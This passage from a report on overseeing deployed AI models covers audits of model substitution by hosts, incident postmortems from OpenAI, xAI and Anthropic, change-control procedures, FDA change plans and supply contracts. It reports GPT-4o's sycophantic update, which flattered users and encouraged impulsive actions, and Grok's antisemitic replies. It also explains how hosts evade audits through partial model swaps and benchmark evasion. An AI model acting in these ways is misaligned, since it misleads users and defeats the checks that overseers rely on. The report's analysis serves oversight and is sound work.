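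The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. The method can't distinguish a change of model from a change of graphics processor. When they asked for details, two providers, Lambda and Nebius, said they could not share them. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter reveal the probabilities.

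A similar project, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), found eight lasting changes in 53 endpoints. Together AI's public list of changes explained one of them. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who knew only the model name in their own code could easily have missed the switch, even though it was announced.

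The worst results come from unofficial resellers, which offer models like GPT-5 more cheaply or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 endpoints at three popular resellers, using a program that identifies a model from its answers to special questions. Eleven endpoints failed, including some sold as GPT-5 that answered more like GLM-4, a much smaller open model.

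Google's own service answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while all three resellers' endpoints scored about 37% under the same model name. These endpoints had passed the identification test, so passing it does not guarantee accurate answers. Their answers to jailbreak prompts were also less harmful than those from Google's service. A researcher who tested safety through a reseller could therefore have reported Gemini as safer than it was.

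Zhang and colleagues chose three popular services out of 17, so the failure rate may not hold for resellers in general, and it is weak evidence about established cloud companies.

Auditors have more trouble with a host that cheats only part of the time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that equality testing did no better than chance when a host replaced a fifth of its answers with answers from a compressed copy of the model. In *API-TAIL*, versions of the test adjusted to tolerate honest differences between hosts used 200 requests and never detected a host that swapped 10% of its answers.

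*API-TAIL* offers a replacement method for auditors who have the named model's weights. They calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Then they adjust for anything that makes the whole batch more or less surprising, such as a host's default settings, and count the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, this caught a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials, and it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 7% of the time. In one trial it never caught the swap, which was to the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. This gap matters because a host could naturally fall back on an older version.

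### What the tests miss

A typical equality test uses 250 answers from the host. If a copy gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, the sample has only about a 2.5% chance of including any, and a single odd answer would barely change the average. The test is therefore unlikely to detect a hidden fault that appears only after a rare phrase.

The Hamming kernel also misses some differences because it compares each position separately. Suppose the trusted copy answers a question about fasting with "Food: six hours" half the time and "Water: two hours" the other half, while a host answers "Food: two hours" and "Water: six hours" equally often. Both produce the same words in each position at the same rates, so the expected distance is zero, even though the host's advice about food is dangerous.

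An auditor sees only the answers sent to its own account. A host could serve a cheaper model to free users, at busy times, or in some countries. It could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model, which Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. The auditor can make this harder by sending the hospital's real questions from the hospital's real account, but a successful check covers only the period in which the auditor ran it.

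Correctly judging whether a host's system matches the reference does not show whether it is safe. The system may differ because the host has fixed a fault, and a system that matches perfectly will have any faults the original has.

Special hardware could verify which model is running. Some recent processors can run a model in a sealed area and issue a signed statement of the code and weights inside it. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by under 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but by 15% with only one. The customer then has to trust the chip maker instead of the host, and the host has to agree to use the feature. The statement wouldn't cover a system prompt or tools that the software firm adds outside the sealed area.

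## How are changes to a running system tested, approved and reversed?

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated version, finishing the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday OpenAI had decided against the update, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

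According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, each of which had looked good when staff tested it alone. One change added a reward signal, one of several scores that steer reinforcement learning, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

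Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the new version's ability and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. But some of the expert staff who had spent time talking to the model said it felt "slightly off". OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but nobody had added a test for it to the launch process. The company launched the new version on the basis of the automated and A/B test results, despite the staff's doubts.

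The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. The model had been trained partly on users' approval, so a test scored largely by users' approval was likely to overstate how good the model was.

OpenAI reversed the update in two stages. Late Sunday night it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. Rolling back fully to an earlier version took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also promised to announce small updates, which it had not done this time because it expected the effect to be subtle.

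### Grok's prompts

xAI's best-known failures of 2025 did not involve retraining a model. At about 3.15 on the morning of 14 May, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. The bot began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated things, such as why business software is hard to replace. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that whoever made it had got around the company's review of prompt changes. It promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watching Grok's answers day and night.

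Less than eight weeks later, Grok's instructions changed again, this time through an update to other software. At about 11 pm on 7 July, the update added a set of old instructions to what Grok received with each post. Grok then produced antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off. Staff had noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July but did not disable the bot until mid-afternoon.

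xAI found the cause by removing instructions and rerunning the bot to see what changed. It blamed three lines, which told Grok not to fear offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. Asked to match the tone of an extremist post, Grok did.

xAI normally tests a new model alone and then with its prompt and tools attached. Those tests could not catch instructions that another piece of software added afterwards. The public record of prompts, which xAI was updating by hand, could not catch them either. Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from that record.

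### Anthropic's serving faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that three faults in the software and settings the company used to run Claude made some of its answers worse in August and September 2025.

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16%.
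- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- New code for choosing the next token exposed a bug that sometimes discarded the most likely one. Anthropic had patched a related problem in December 2024 and removed the patch in August, believing that it had fixed the cause. The old patch had in fact been hiding the deeper bug.

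Anthropic ordinarily runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the system, and releases changes to small "canary" groups of users first. None of this caught the faults in time. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so the faults did not show in its benchmark scores. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' complaints also contradicted each other. Anthropic's system tends to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so the minority who reached the wrong server usually kept getting bad answers, while most people saw nothing wrong.

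The first fault lasted six weeks on Anthropic's own service. The company finished rolling out the repair there and on Google's cloud on 16 September, but was still rolling it out to Amazon's Bedrock when it published its account. A hospital that uses a model through a cloud host may wait longer for a repair than one that buys directly from the developer.

### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic received more complaints in spring 2026, this time about Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes to the product around the model.

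On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. It restored the old default on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers. On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it again at every turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce inside the company.

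The third change, made on 16 April, was a short addition to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the limits on 20 April. The mistake resembled the forty-word limit in the hospital example.

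After the 2025 faults, Anthropic had promised more sensitive tests, mainly for its serving systems. It will now also test the product, running a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. More of its staff will use the same build as customers. Any change that might make the model less capable will also go through a "soak period" of limited use before wider release.

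All these accounts come from the companies, and outsiders can't check most of the details. But the companies blame their own poor decisions as well as bad luck, and Anthropic credits users with helping to find the problem in its cases.

### A procedure for changes

Take an ordinary change to the hospital's assistant. Patients complain that its answers are too long, so the software firm wants to add a word limit to the system prompt. It also plans to move to the developer's newest model in the same week. A careful firm would go about it like this:

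1. Record the configuration. The firm saves every part of it, including permissions and settings, and keeps that version ready to run. Software should take the record from the live system, since people who copy it by hand can miss something, as xAI did.
2. Classify the change by what it could affect. The number of altered lines is a bad guide, because one sentence in a prompt reaches every conversation.
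3. Rerun the relevant safety tests on the old and new versions with the same questions. The firm should test the word limit and the new model separately, so that it can tell which one causes a problem, and then together, because patients will get both.
4. Obtain approval from somebody who did not make the change and has the power to refuse it. The firm should set the pass marks before it sees the results. It also needs a technical lock that keeps an unapproved prompt away from patients.
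5. Roll out in stages. The new version might answer 1% of conversations, then 10%, then all of them, with a fixed wait between stages.
6. Monitor both versions. Useful signs include complaints, calls transferred to staff, failed bookings and a sample of answers that a nurse has read. Patients' approval is worth recording too, but a patient may well like an answer that leaves out a warning.
7. Roll back if the results cross a limit that the firm set in advance, such as two confirmed errors in fasting instructions.

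The classification decides how much testing a change gets. For this assistant it could look as follows.

| Change | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|
| A new leaflet or clinic timetable | Questions that the document should answer |
| New wording in the system prompt | Medical cautions, emergency referrals, and harmful and harmless requests in every language patients use |
| A new tool or wider permission | Whole tasks in a test copy of the appointment system, including tools that fail or disappear halfway |
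| Compressed weights, a new host or new serving software | Side-by-side runs of old and new on the same requests, including tool calls |
| Fine-tuning or a new model | All of the above |

Step 4 would have mattered most at OpenAI. The company had a warning and favourable numbers, but no agreed rule for what to do when they conflicted. A firm can write such a rule beforehand, for example that it will delay a launch until somebody has investigated any doubts a tester raises. This will sometimes delay a good update unnecessarily, but that seems acceptable if the old version works.

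Rolling back to the old model does not restore an appointment that the new one cancelled or remove a mistake that the assistant saved in its memory, so the firm also needs a list of affected patients. It may also reopen a security hole that the new version closed. Emergency repairs are changes that need testing too. OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt was probably a sensible stopgap, but a hurried prompt can itself do harm, so a firm should at least put it through the full tests the next day.

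### What the deployer needs from the developer

The software firm and the hospital need information from the developer to follow this procedure well. Williams and colleagues note that a downstream developer who lacks information about the underlying model may be unable to find or reduce the risks of its own changes. The original developer is unlikely to foresee every change its customers will make. A useful handover document would cover four things.

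- Limits. These are the model's known weaknesses and the uses the developer has not tested. The hospital would want to know if nobody had tried questions about children's doses, or tested refusals in Korean.
- Test conditions. The developer should give the configuration behind each published result, along with the number of conversations and how it judged the answers. If a filter or an older model handled some of the requests, as happens with Claude Fable 5, the document should make that clear.
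- Version notices. Each notice should give the date and content of a change, the test results before and after it, and how long the old version will remain available. A customer also needs a fixed version name that always refers to the same model. (Whether the developer has to give notice depends largely on the contract.)
- A route for reporting incidents. The hospital needs a contact who can act at night, and instructions on which records to send and which patient details to remove. The developer should use the same route to warn the hospital about faults that it finds itself.

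Public notices only partly help users find out how a fault affected them. *Model output quality* (2025) is Anthropic's log of the September 2025 faults. On 12 September Anthropic posted there that it had identified the causes and that one of the faults also affected Claude Opus 3. Five days later it linked to the full explanation. A hospital could learn from such a log that a model had been faulty, but it would still have to work out which of its patients had received bad answers.

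### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the new version of the assistant gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000. If each conversation has the same independent chance p of going wrong, the chance that a test of n conversations contains no fault at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 3,000 conversations this is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.74. The firm would miss the fault 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the firm needs n large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ is no more than 0.05:

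n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

So it needs about 30,000 conversations. A handy approximation for rare faults is 3 divided by p.

The same formula works for the rates that Anthropic reported for its misrouted requests in 2025, if each request counts as one trial.

| Share affected | Chance that 3,000 trials miss it | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (Anthropic's worst hour) | Practically zero | 18 |
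| 0.8% (the first weeks) | Practically zero | 373 |
| 0.18% (the peak on Bedrock) | 0.4% | 1,663 |
| 0.01% (the hospital example) | 74% | About 30,000 |
| 0.0004% (the upper limit on Google's cloud) | 99% | About 749,000 |

Anthropic's first fault was common enough to turn up in a modest test, but the company still missed it for weeks. The formula holds only if the test runs on the system people actually use and the tester recognises a fault on sight. Anthropic has since said it will test its live servers continuously, which deals with the first condition. The second is harder to meet, and if a checker notices only half of the dangerous answers, the firm needs 60,000 conversations instead of 30,000.

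False alarms add to the work of testing. A test of 30,000 conversations would contain about three dangerous answers on average. If a checking program wrongly flags 1% of good answers, somebody would also have to read about 300 false alarms.

A clean test result is also easy to over-interpret. If 3,000 test conversations contain no faults, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true fault rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An assistant that has 200,000 conversations a year could still go wrong in up to about 200 of them.

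Comparing two versions takes far more data. Suppose an update doubles the rate of dangerous answers from 1 to 2 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need roughly 235,000 conversations with each version, which is more than most hospitals could ever collect.

A test aimed at a suspected fault can find it with far fewer questions. The assistant might go wrong only with diabetic patients who ask about fasting. If they account for one conversation in 1,000 and the assistant gives one in ten of them a dangerous answer, the overall rate is the same 1 in 10,000. But a nurse who suspects the problem can write questions that such patients would ask, and 29 of them give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The difficulty, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy, is thinking of the right question before launch.

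Staged rollout limits the harm from faults that nobody anticipated. Suppose the software firm serves many hospitals and handles 100,000 conversations a day. After a full launch, a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations would affect ten patients a day. If the new version handled only 1% of conversations, the fault would affect one patient every ten days. If the firm takes two days to notice a complaint and respond, the staged rollout would harm far fewer patients during that time.

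But at 1%, the firm needs 30 days to collect 30,000 conversations, compared with three days at 10%. And if the first 1% all come from one English-speaking hospital, a fault that appears only in Korean will not show up however long the firm waits. A reasonable compromise is to choose the first group at random across hospitals and languages, then widen access in steps. OpenAI gave its faulty update to everyone within two days and then watched for problems.

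### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve many significant changes to a medical device before the manufacturer can make them. This requirement works less well for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months than for a device such as a pacemaker. In 2019 the agency proposed a way to approve a series of changes together, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how it works. FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a statute gives the agency the power to authorise these change control plans.

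A predetermined change control plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each change that the manufacturer intends to make and the performance it expects afterwards. It also specifies whether updates will happen automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same one.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install it. It includes the pass marks.
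3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the tests control the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without asking again, as long as it follows the protocol. The manufacturer has to test each change separately and all of them together, and compare the new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. The comparison with the original is needed because, if each version could be slightly worse than the one before, a device could become much worse over ten updates without failing a test.

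If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the manufacturer has to record the failure and leave the change out. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device will generally be legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users that the device has a plan, what has changed, how well the current version performs and how they will hear about updates, for example through a version history.

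### Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a letter of 7 November 2025, the FDA cleared a plan that allows Imvaria to alter the model's design, train it on new data, and add inputs such as the patient's age, sex and lung function (FDA, 2025). The model must still use the CT scan. Each new version has to perform about as well as the previous one and pass the same statistical tests as the original.

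Imvaria has since built a second version under the plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 uses the scan together with age, sex and a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. When that measurement is missing, the system uses version 1 instead, as it did for 29 patients.

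| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The protocol required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 points worse on either measure. Both ranges stayed well above −10, so version 2 passed. It identified three more of the 83 patients with the disease and correctly cleared three more of the other 217, but these gains could be due to chance.

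Ten points is a generous margin for a device that originally identified only 41% of cases. The minimums from the original tests provide some protection, since each version must be shown to detect more than 30% of cases and correctly clear more than 80% of other patients. Reusing the same 300 patients is also a weakness, because a company that tries many designs on them could end up with one that happens to suit that group. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues kept these patients out of the training data, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. One of the co-authors is Imvaria's chief executive.

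Most AI devices don't have such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. The final guidance came out only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since. The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

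### Plans for general models

Fibresolve answers one yes-or-no question, and Imvaria can check its answers against patients whose diagnosis doctors have settled, usually with a tissue sample. A general model does thousands of tasks, many of which have no correct answer. The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. A general chatbot hardly has an intended use in that sense, because it helps people with tasks as varied as doing homework, coping with grief and filing tax returns.

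The GPT-4o update would have been difficult to fit into such a plan. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with many small adjustments to training. A plan would have needed a pass mark for every behaviour those adjustments might disturb. Approval in advance works only for risks that somebody has already thought of, and OpenAI had no launch test for the behaviour that went wrong.

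Some of the FDA's rules would still have helped. A developer of any model can set its pass criteria before testing, test changes in combination as well as singly, compare each version with the original as well as the previous one, and keep a public version history. Anthropic's new rules for Claude Code's prompt resemble a modification protocol, although the company both wrote them and decides whether it has met them. The FDA's plans are enforceable because the manufacturer needs the agency's permission to sell the device. A voluntary plan for a general model would lack that enforcement, and the developer could rewrite it before launching a version that would not meet it.

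The idea fits the hospital's assistant much better because the assistant has a narrow job. The hospital and the software firm could agree to let the firm add leaflets, reword the prompt and move to a newer version of the same model, as long as the assistant still answers a fixed set of fasting questions correctly and sends patients with chest pain to the emergency line. Suggesting doses would be a new use and need fresh approval. The plan would fail if the developer or the cloud host changed the model without notice, because the firm wouldn't know it had anything to test.

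Aviation has a longer history of approving changes made by someone other than the original manufacturer, and Williams and colleagues use it as one of their case studies. In the United States, a company that wants to make a major change to another manufacturer's aircraft design needs a supplemental type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. Changes with no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or airworthiness are minor and go through a simpler process. A change that is extensive enough requires a new certificate for the whole design. A supplemental certificate covers a specific change to specific aircraft, and whoever installs the change must check that it is compatible with earlier modifications.

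A similar system of graded approvals would suit downstream developers, who also make their changes on top of other people's work. But an engineer can weigh a new seat and calculate how it shifts an aircraft's balance, while the effects of fine-tuning are much less predictable. An approval for an AI modification would therefore have to cover the tested version itself, not just the method used to make it.

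## What can licences and supply contracts control?

The FDA can enforce a change plan because a manufacturer needs its permission to sell the device. Statutes impose some duties on the companies behind the hospital's assistant, but these companies control one another mostly by contract. A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, and the developer may never have dealt with the hospital, let alone its patients. So the developer makes its direct customer responsible for what everyone further down the supply chain does, and expects that customer to impose similar terms, which lawyers call flow-down terms, on the next one.

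### From the developer to the patient

In the May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard agreement for business customers, the customer promises that it will not break the law or OpenAI's policies and "will not permit End Users to" do so. OpenAI holds the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through the customer's own application. If a software firm built a hospital's assistant on OpenAI's model and a patient got it to write malware, the firm, as the customer, would be responsible.

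According to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, a revised agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, so some of the wording may have changed. Large customers often negotiate their own terms, as governments do for military use.

The limits on use are partly in the agreement and partly in separate documents that OpenAI can update more easily. One of these, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), states that its services are not meant to help with "the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". Moving an appointment is clearly neither. Telling a patient when to stop eating before an operation is closer to treatment, so a careful firm would ask OpenAI about it in writing. The firm also can't put protected health information through the service until it has signed a separate healthcare addendum.

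OpenAI's customers may not use the model's answers to build a competing model. If OpenAI delivers software to run on a customer's own machines, the customer may not "modify, redistribute, or sublicense" it. Customers also may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations".

OpenAI backs the rule on safeguards with a financial incentive. It normally covers a customer's costs if somebody claims the model's output infringes their copyright or other intellectual property. The customer loses that cover if it or one of its users switched off or ignored the relevant safety features, or if it had no right to use the files it fine-tuned the model on. The software firm would therefore want the hospital's written permission before training the model on old replies to patients.

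OpenAI may use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not to improve its services unless the customer agrees. If a user breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that person, and can suspend them itself if the customer is slow to act. It can also suspend the customer, without warning if necessary.

A cloud host adds another contract to the chain. Databricks, a data company that offers OpenAI's models to its own customers, reprints OpenAI's *Usage policies* in its documentation. In the reprinted text, OpenAI reserves "all rights to withhold access" where it reasonably thinks this necessary. A reprinted policy is easy to overlook, whereas customers normally have to accept a review of their prompts before they can use Anthropic's strongest models on Amazon's Bedrock.

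Patients may see only a line about not misusing the website in place of OpenAI's full rules. The firm is still liable to OpenAI for all of them, but the person most able to break a rule may never have seen it.

### Licences that disappear

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot control use by suspending accounts, so it relies on a licence. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use. Licences written for AI models often restrict use, for example by banning military applications or requiring users to prevent misinformation. They also commonly require anyone who builds an application on the model to include the original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence.

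Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, investigated how often such terms survive. They followed licences from training datasets to models, and from models to finished applications:

1. They collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, up to 22 April 2025.
2. They took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for Python files that named them.
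3. They analysed the code to check that each program really ran the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories (projects on GitHub), which used 6,999 of the models.
4. They scanned each repository for licences and checked every link between a model and an application against a table of which licences are compatible.

Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) conflicted with the model's licence. In 84.9% of those conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of applications built on models with AI-specific licences kept an AI-specific licence. Applications built on models with non-commercial licences kept a non-commercial licence in 6.7% of cases.

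Licence restrictions began to disappear earlier in the chain, between dataset and model. Only 20.7% of the models trained on datasets with a non-commercial licence had a non-commercial licence themselves. For share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts the work to pass it on under the same terms, the figure was 3.9%.

These numbers probably overstate how many people broke a licence. A typical program contains only the model's name and downloads the weights from Hugging Face when somebody runs it. The weights still come with their original licence, and the MIT label on the program may be meant to cover only the program's own code. Lawyers could disagree about whether the program must also include the model's terms.

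The conflict rate also depends heavily on the compatibility table. For the same step, it was 3.2% with the European Commission's table and 1.1% with one from an earlier study. Both figures are likely to be too low, because those tables were designed for ordinary software and miss restrictions on use. But the gap means most of the 35.5% comes from how Jewitt and colleagues interpreted the AI licences.

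The loss matters for control after release even where nobody has broken a licence. Suppose the hospital's software firm copies a chat program labelled with the MIT licence. The firm has no reason to check whether the underlying model's licence bans medical use. Jewitt and colleagues found that 86.4% of the conflicts at this last step could be fixed by choosing a different licence for the application, which suggests carelessness more than evasion. If a model was trained on data that nobody may use commercially, relabelling can't help, and a firm that wants to sell its product needs a different model.

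### What customers get when a model changes

Suppliers make much weaker promises than their customers do. Under its standard agreement, OpenAI notifies a customer if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement, on thirty days' notice. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms* (2026) still listed this right in August 2026.

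Because the clause covers only "functionality", it might not have applied to the flattering version of GPT-4o, which could still do everything its predecessor did. Five business days also leaves little time to discover a rare fault. A hospital assistant with 200,000 conversations a year has about 3,800 in a week. If the update made it give dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, there would be only a 32% chance of even one such answer in that week, and somebody would still have to notice it before the right to leave expired.

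A fixed version protects the customer only until the developer retires it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gives notice so that customers can test and move to a replacement. Preview models may be retired with as little as two weeks' notice, and safety concerns can shorten the notice for any model. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

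The retirement date also depends on how the customer bought the model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to developers through its programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Business customers could use it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

Companies that resell access to models set their own dates for withdrawing them. GitHub (2026) gave users of its Copilot programming assistant 35 days' notice that it would drop several models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Two days after the deadline, it edited the notice because a Google model on the original list was no longer being retired.

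The data company Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* warned customers that requests naming a retired model would fail after 1 May. The list contained Claude Opus 4 and two open-weight models from OpenAI. Customers could download the OpenAI models and run them elsewhere, but they could not do this with Claude.

The other protections in OpenAI's standard agreement are modest too. It leaves acceptance testing, in which a buyer checks a product before agreeing to take it, to the customer, who is solely responsible for judging whether the output is accurate and suitable. Once a year the customer may ask for a copy of an independent audit, but the audit covers security, not how the model behaves. The customer must promptly report unauthorised access to its account, but the main agreement does not require OpenAI to report that a model has been giving bad answers.

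A customer that has committed to a minimum spend and leaves early must pay the remainder at once, unless it ends the contract "for cause". It is unclear whether a disappointing update would count as cause.

The imbalance is greatest in liability. Each side's total liability is generally limited to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose the software firm pays OpenAI $60,000 a year, and a court orders it to pay an injured patient $500,000. The firm could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI, and would probably recover nothing, because OpenAI doesn't guarantee that answers are correct.

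The cap does not apply when one side has promised to cover the other's losses from outside claims, and the customer makes this promise for claims related to its own application. So if the patient sued OpenAI instead, the firm might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages in full. This is a reasonable way to make firms careful about what they build, but it works badly when the developer's own update caused the harm.

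### A set of clauses for a replaced model

The hospital has little hope of renegotiating OpenAI's terms, but it can bargain with the software firm. Its contract could include the following clauses:

1. Fixed configuration. An annex lists the model version, system prompt, tools, filters and host. The firm may not change any of them except under clauses 2 to 4.
2. Notice. The firm gives 60 days' written notice of a new model. If its own supplier allows less time, it tells the hospital within two working days of finding out.
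3. Acceptance test. The firm runs an agreed set of questions on the old and new versions, including 300 about fasting. One wrong fasting time is a failure, and so is any message about chest pain that the assistant doesn't send to the emergency line.
4. Refusal. If the new version fails, the old one stays in use for as long as it exists. After that, the firm replaces the assistant with links to leaflets and a telephone number, and charges nothing until a version passes.
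5. Incidents. The firm reports any dangerous answer within 24 hours and identifies the patients who may have received one. It passes on its suppliers' warnings just as fast.
6. Audit. The hospital may inspect test results and the record of changes, and may send its own test questions to the live assistant without warning.
7. Exit. The hospital may leave without penalty if the assistant has been unavailable for 30 days, or if the firm makes a change without approval. The firm hands over the prompt, the test questions and the conversation records in a usable format.
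8. Liability. The firm is liable for up to $2 million for harm to patients, and carries insurance for that amount.

Suppose the developer announces on 2 March that it will retire the model on 6 April. That is only 35 days away, so the firm can't give the hospital 60 days' notice. It tells the hospital on 4 March and runs the test a week later. The new model gives diabetic patients the wrong fasting time in two answers out of 300. The firm rewrites the prompt, repeats the whole test on 18 March and finds no errors. It moves a tenth of conversations to the new version on 22 March and the rest by 1 April, five days before the old one is retired.

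If the second test had also failed, the patients would have had leaflets and a telephone number from 6 April, which would have been inconvenient but safe. Even a test of 300 questions with no errors can't rule out an error rate of just under 1%, so the hospital still needs the clauses on incidents and liability.

Clause 4 is the weak point because the firm can promise to keep the old version only for as long as its own supplier keeps it. A firm that runs open weights on its own servers could promise to keep a version for years, but it would have to find and fix faults without the developer's help.

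### OpenAI and Cursor

A customer can also lose access to a model because of who owns the company that supplies it. Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among models from several developers. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which by then included xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion in a deal that closed on 14 August 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026).

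On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel for a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and pointed to Musk's admission under oath, earlier in the year, that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

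OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of anything, and praised its team. It gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for, but refused to supply new models during that time. Cursor's users would therefore go without OpenAI's next model, Astra, well before they lost the existing ones.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave, since it sells a competing programming tool, Codex. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the research firm IDC, makes this point and describes access to models as having become "a competitive instrument". An outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered. The motives hardly made a difference under the contract, because a developer with a right to cancel after a change of owner doesn't have to prove a breach.

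The damage to Cursor was probably limited. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cursor attributed only about 5% of its users' traffic to OpenAI's models and already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI business. According to IDC, developers with their own OpenAI accounts could also keep using supported models inside Cursor. These developers would have contracts directly with OpenAI, so OpenAI could act against one of them without going through SpaceX.

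Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* described the November date as a proposal that could change, and Moon (2026) noted in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* that Cursor could choose an earlier one. Neither company appears to have confirmed publicly that access ended on 12 November.

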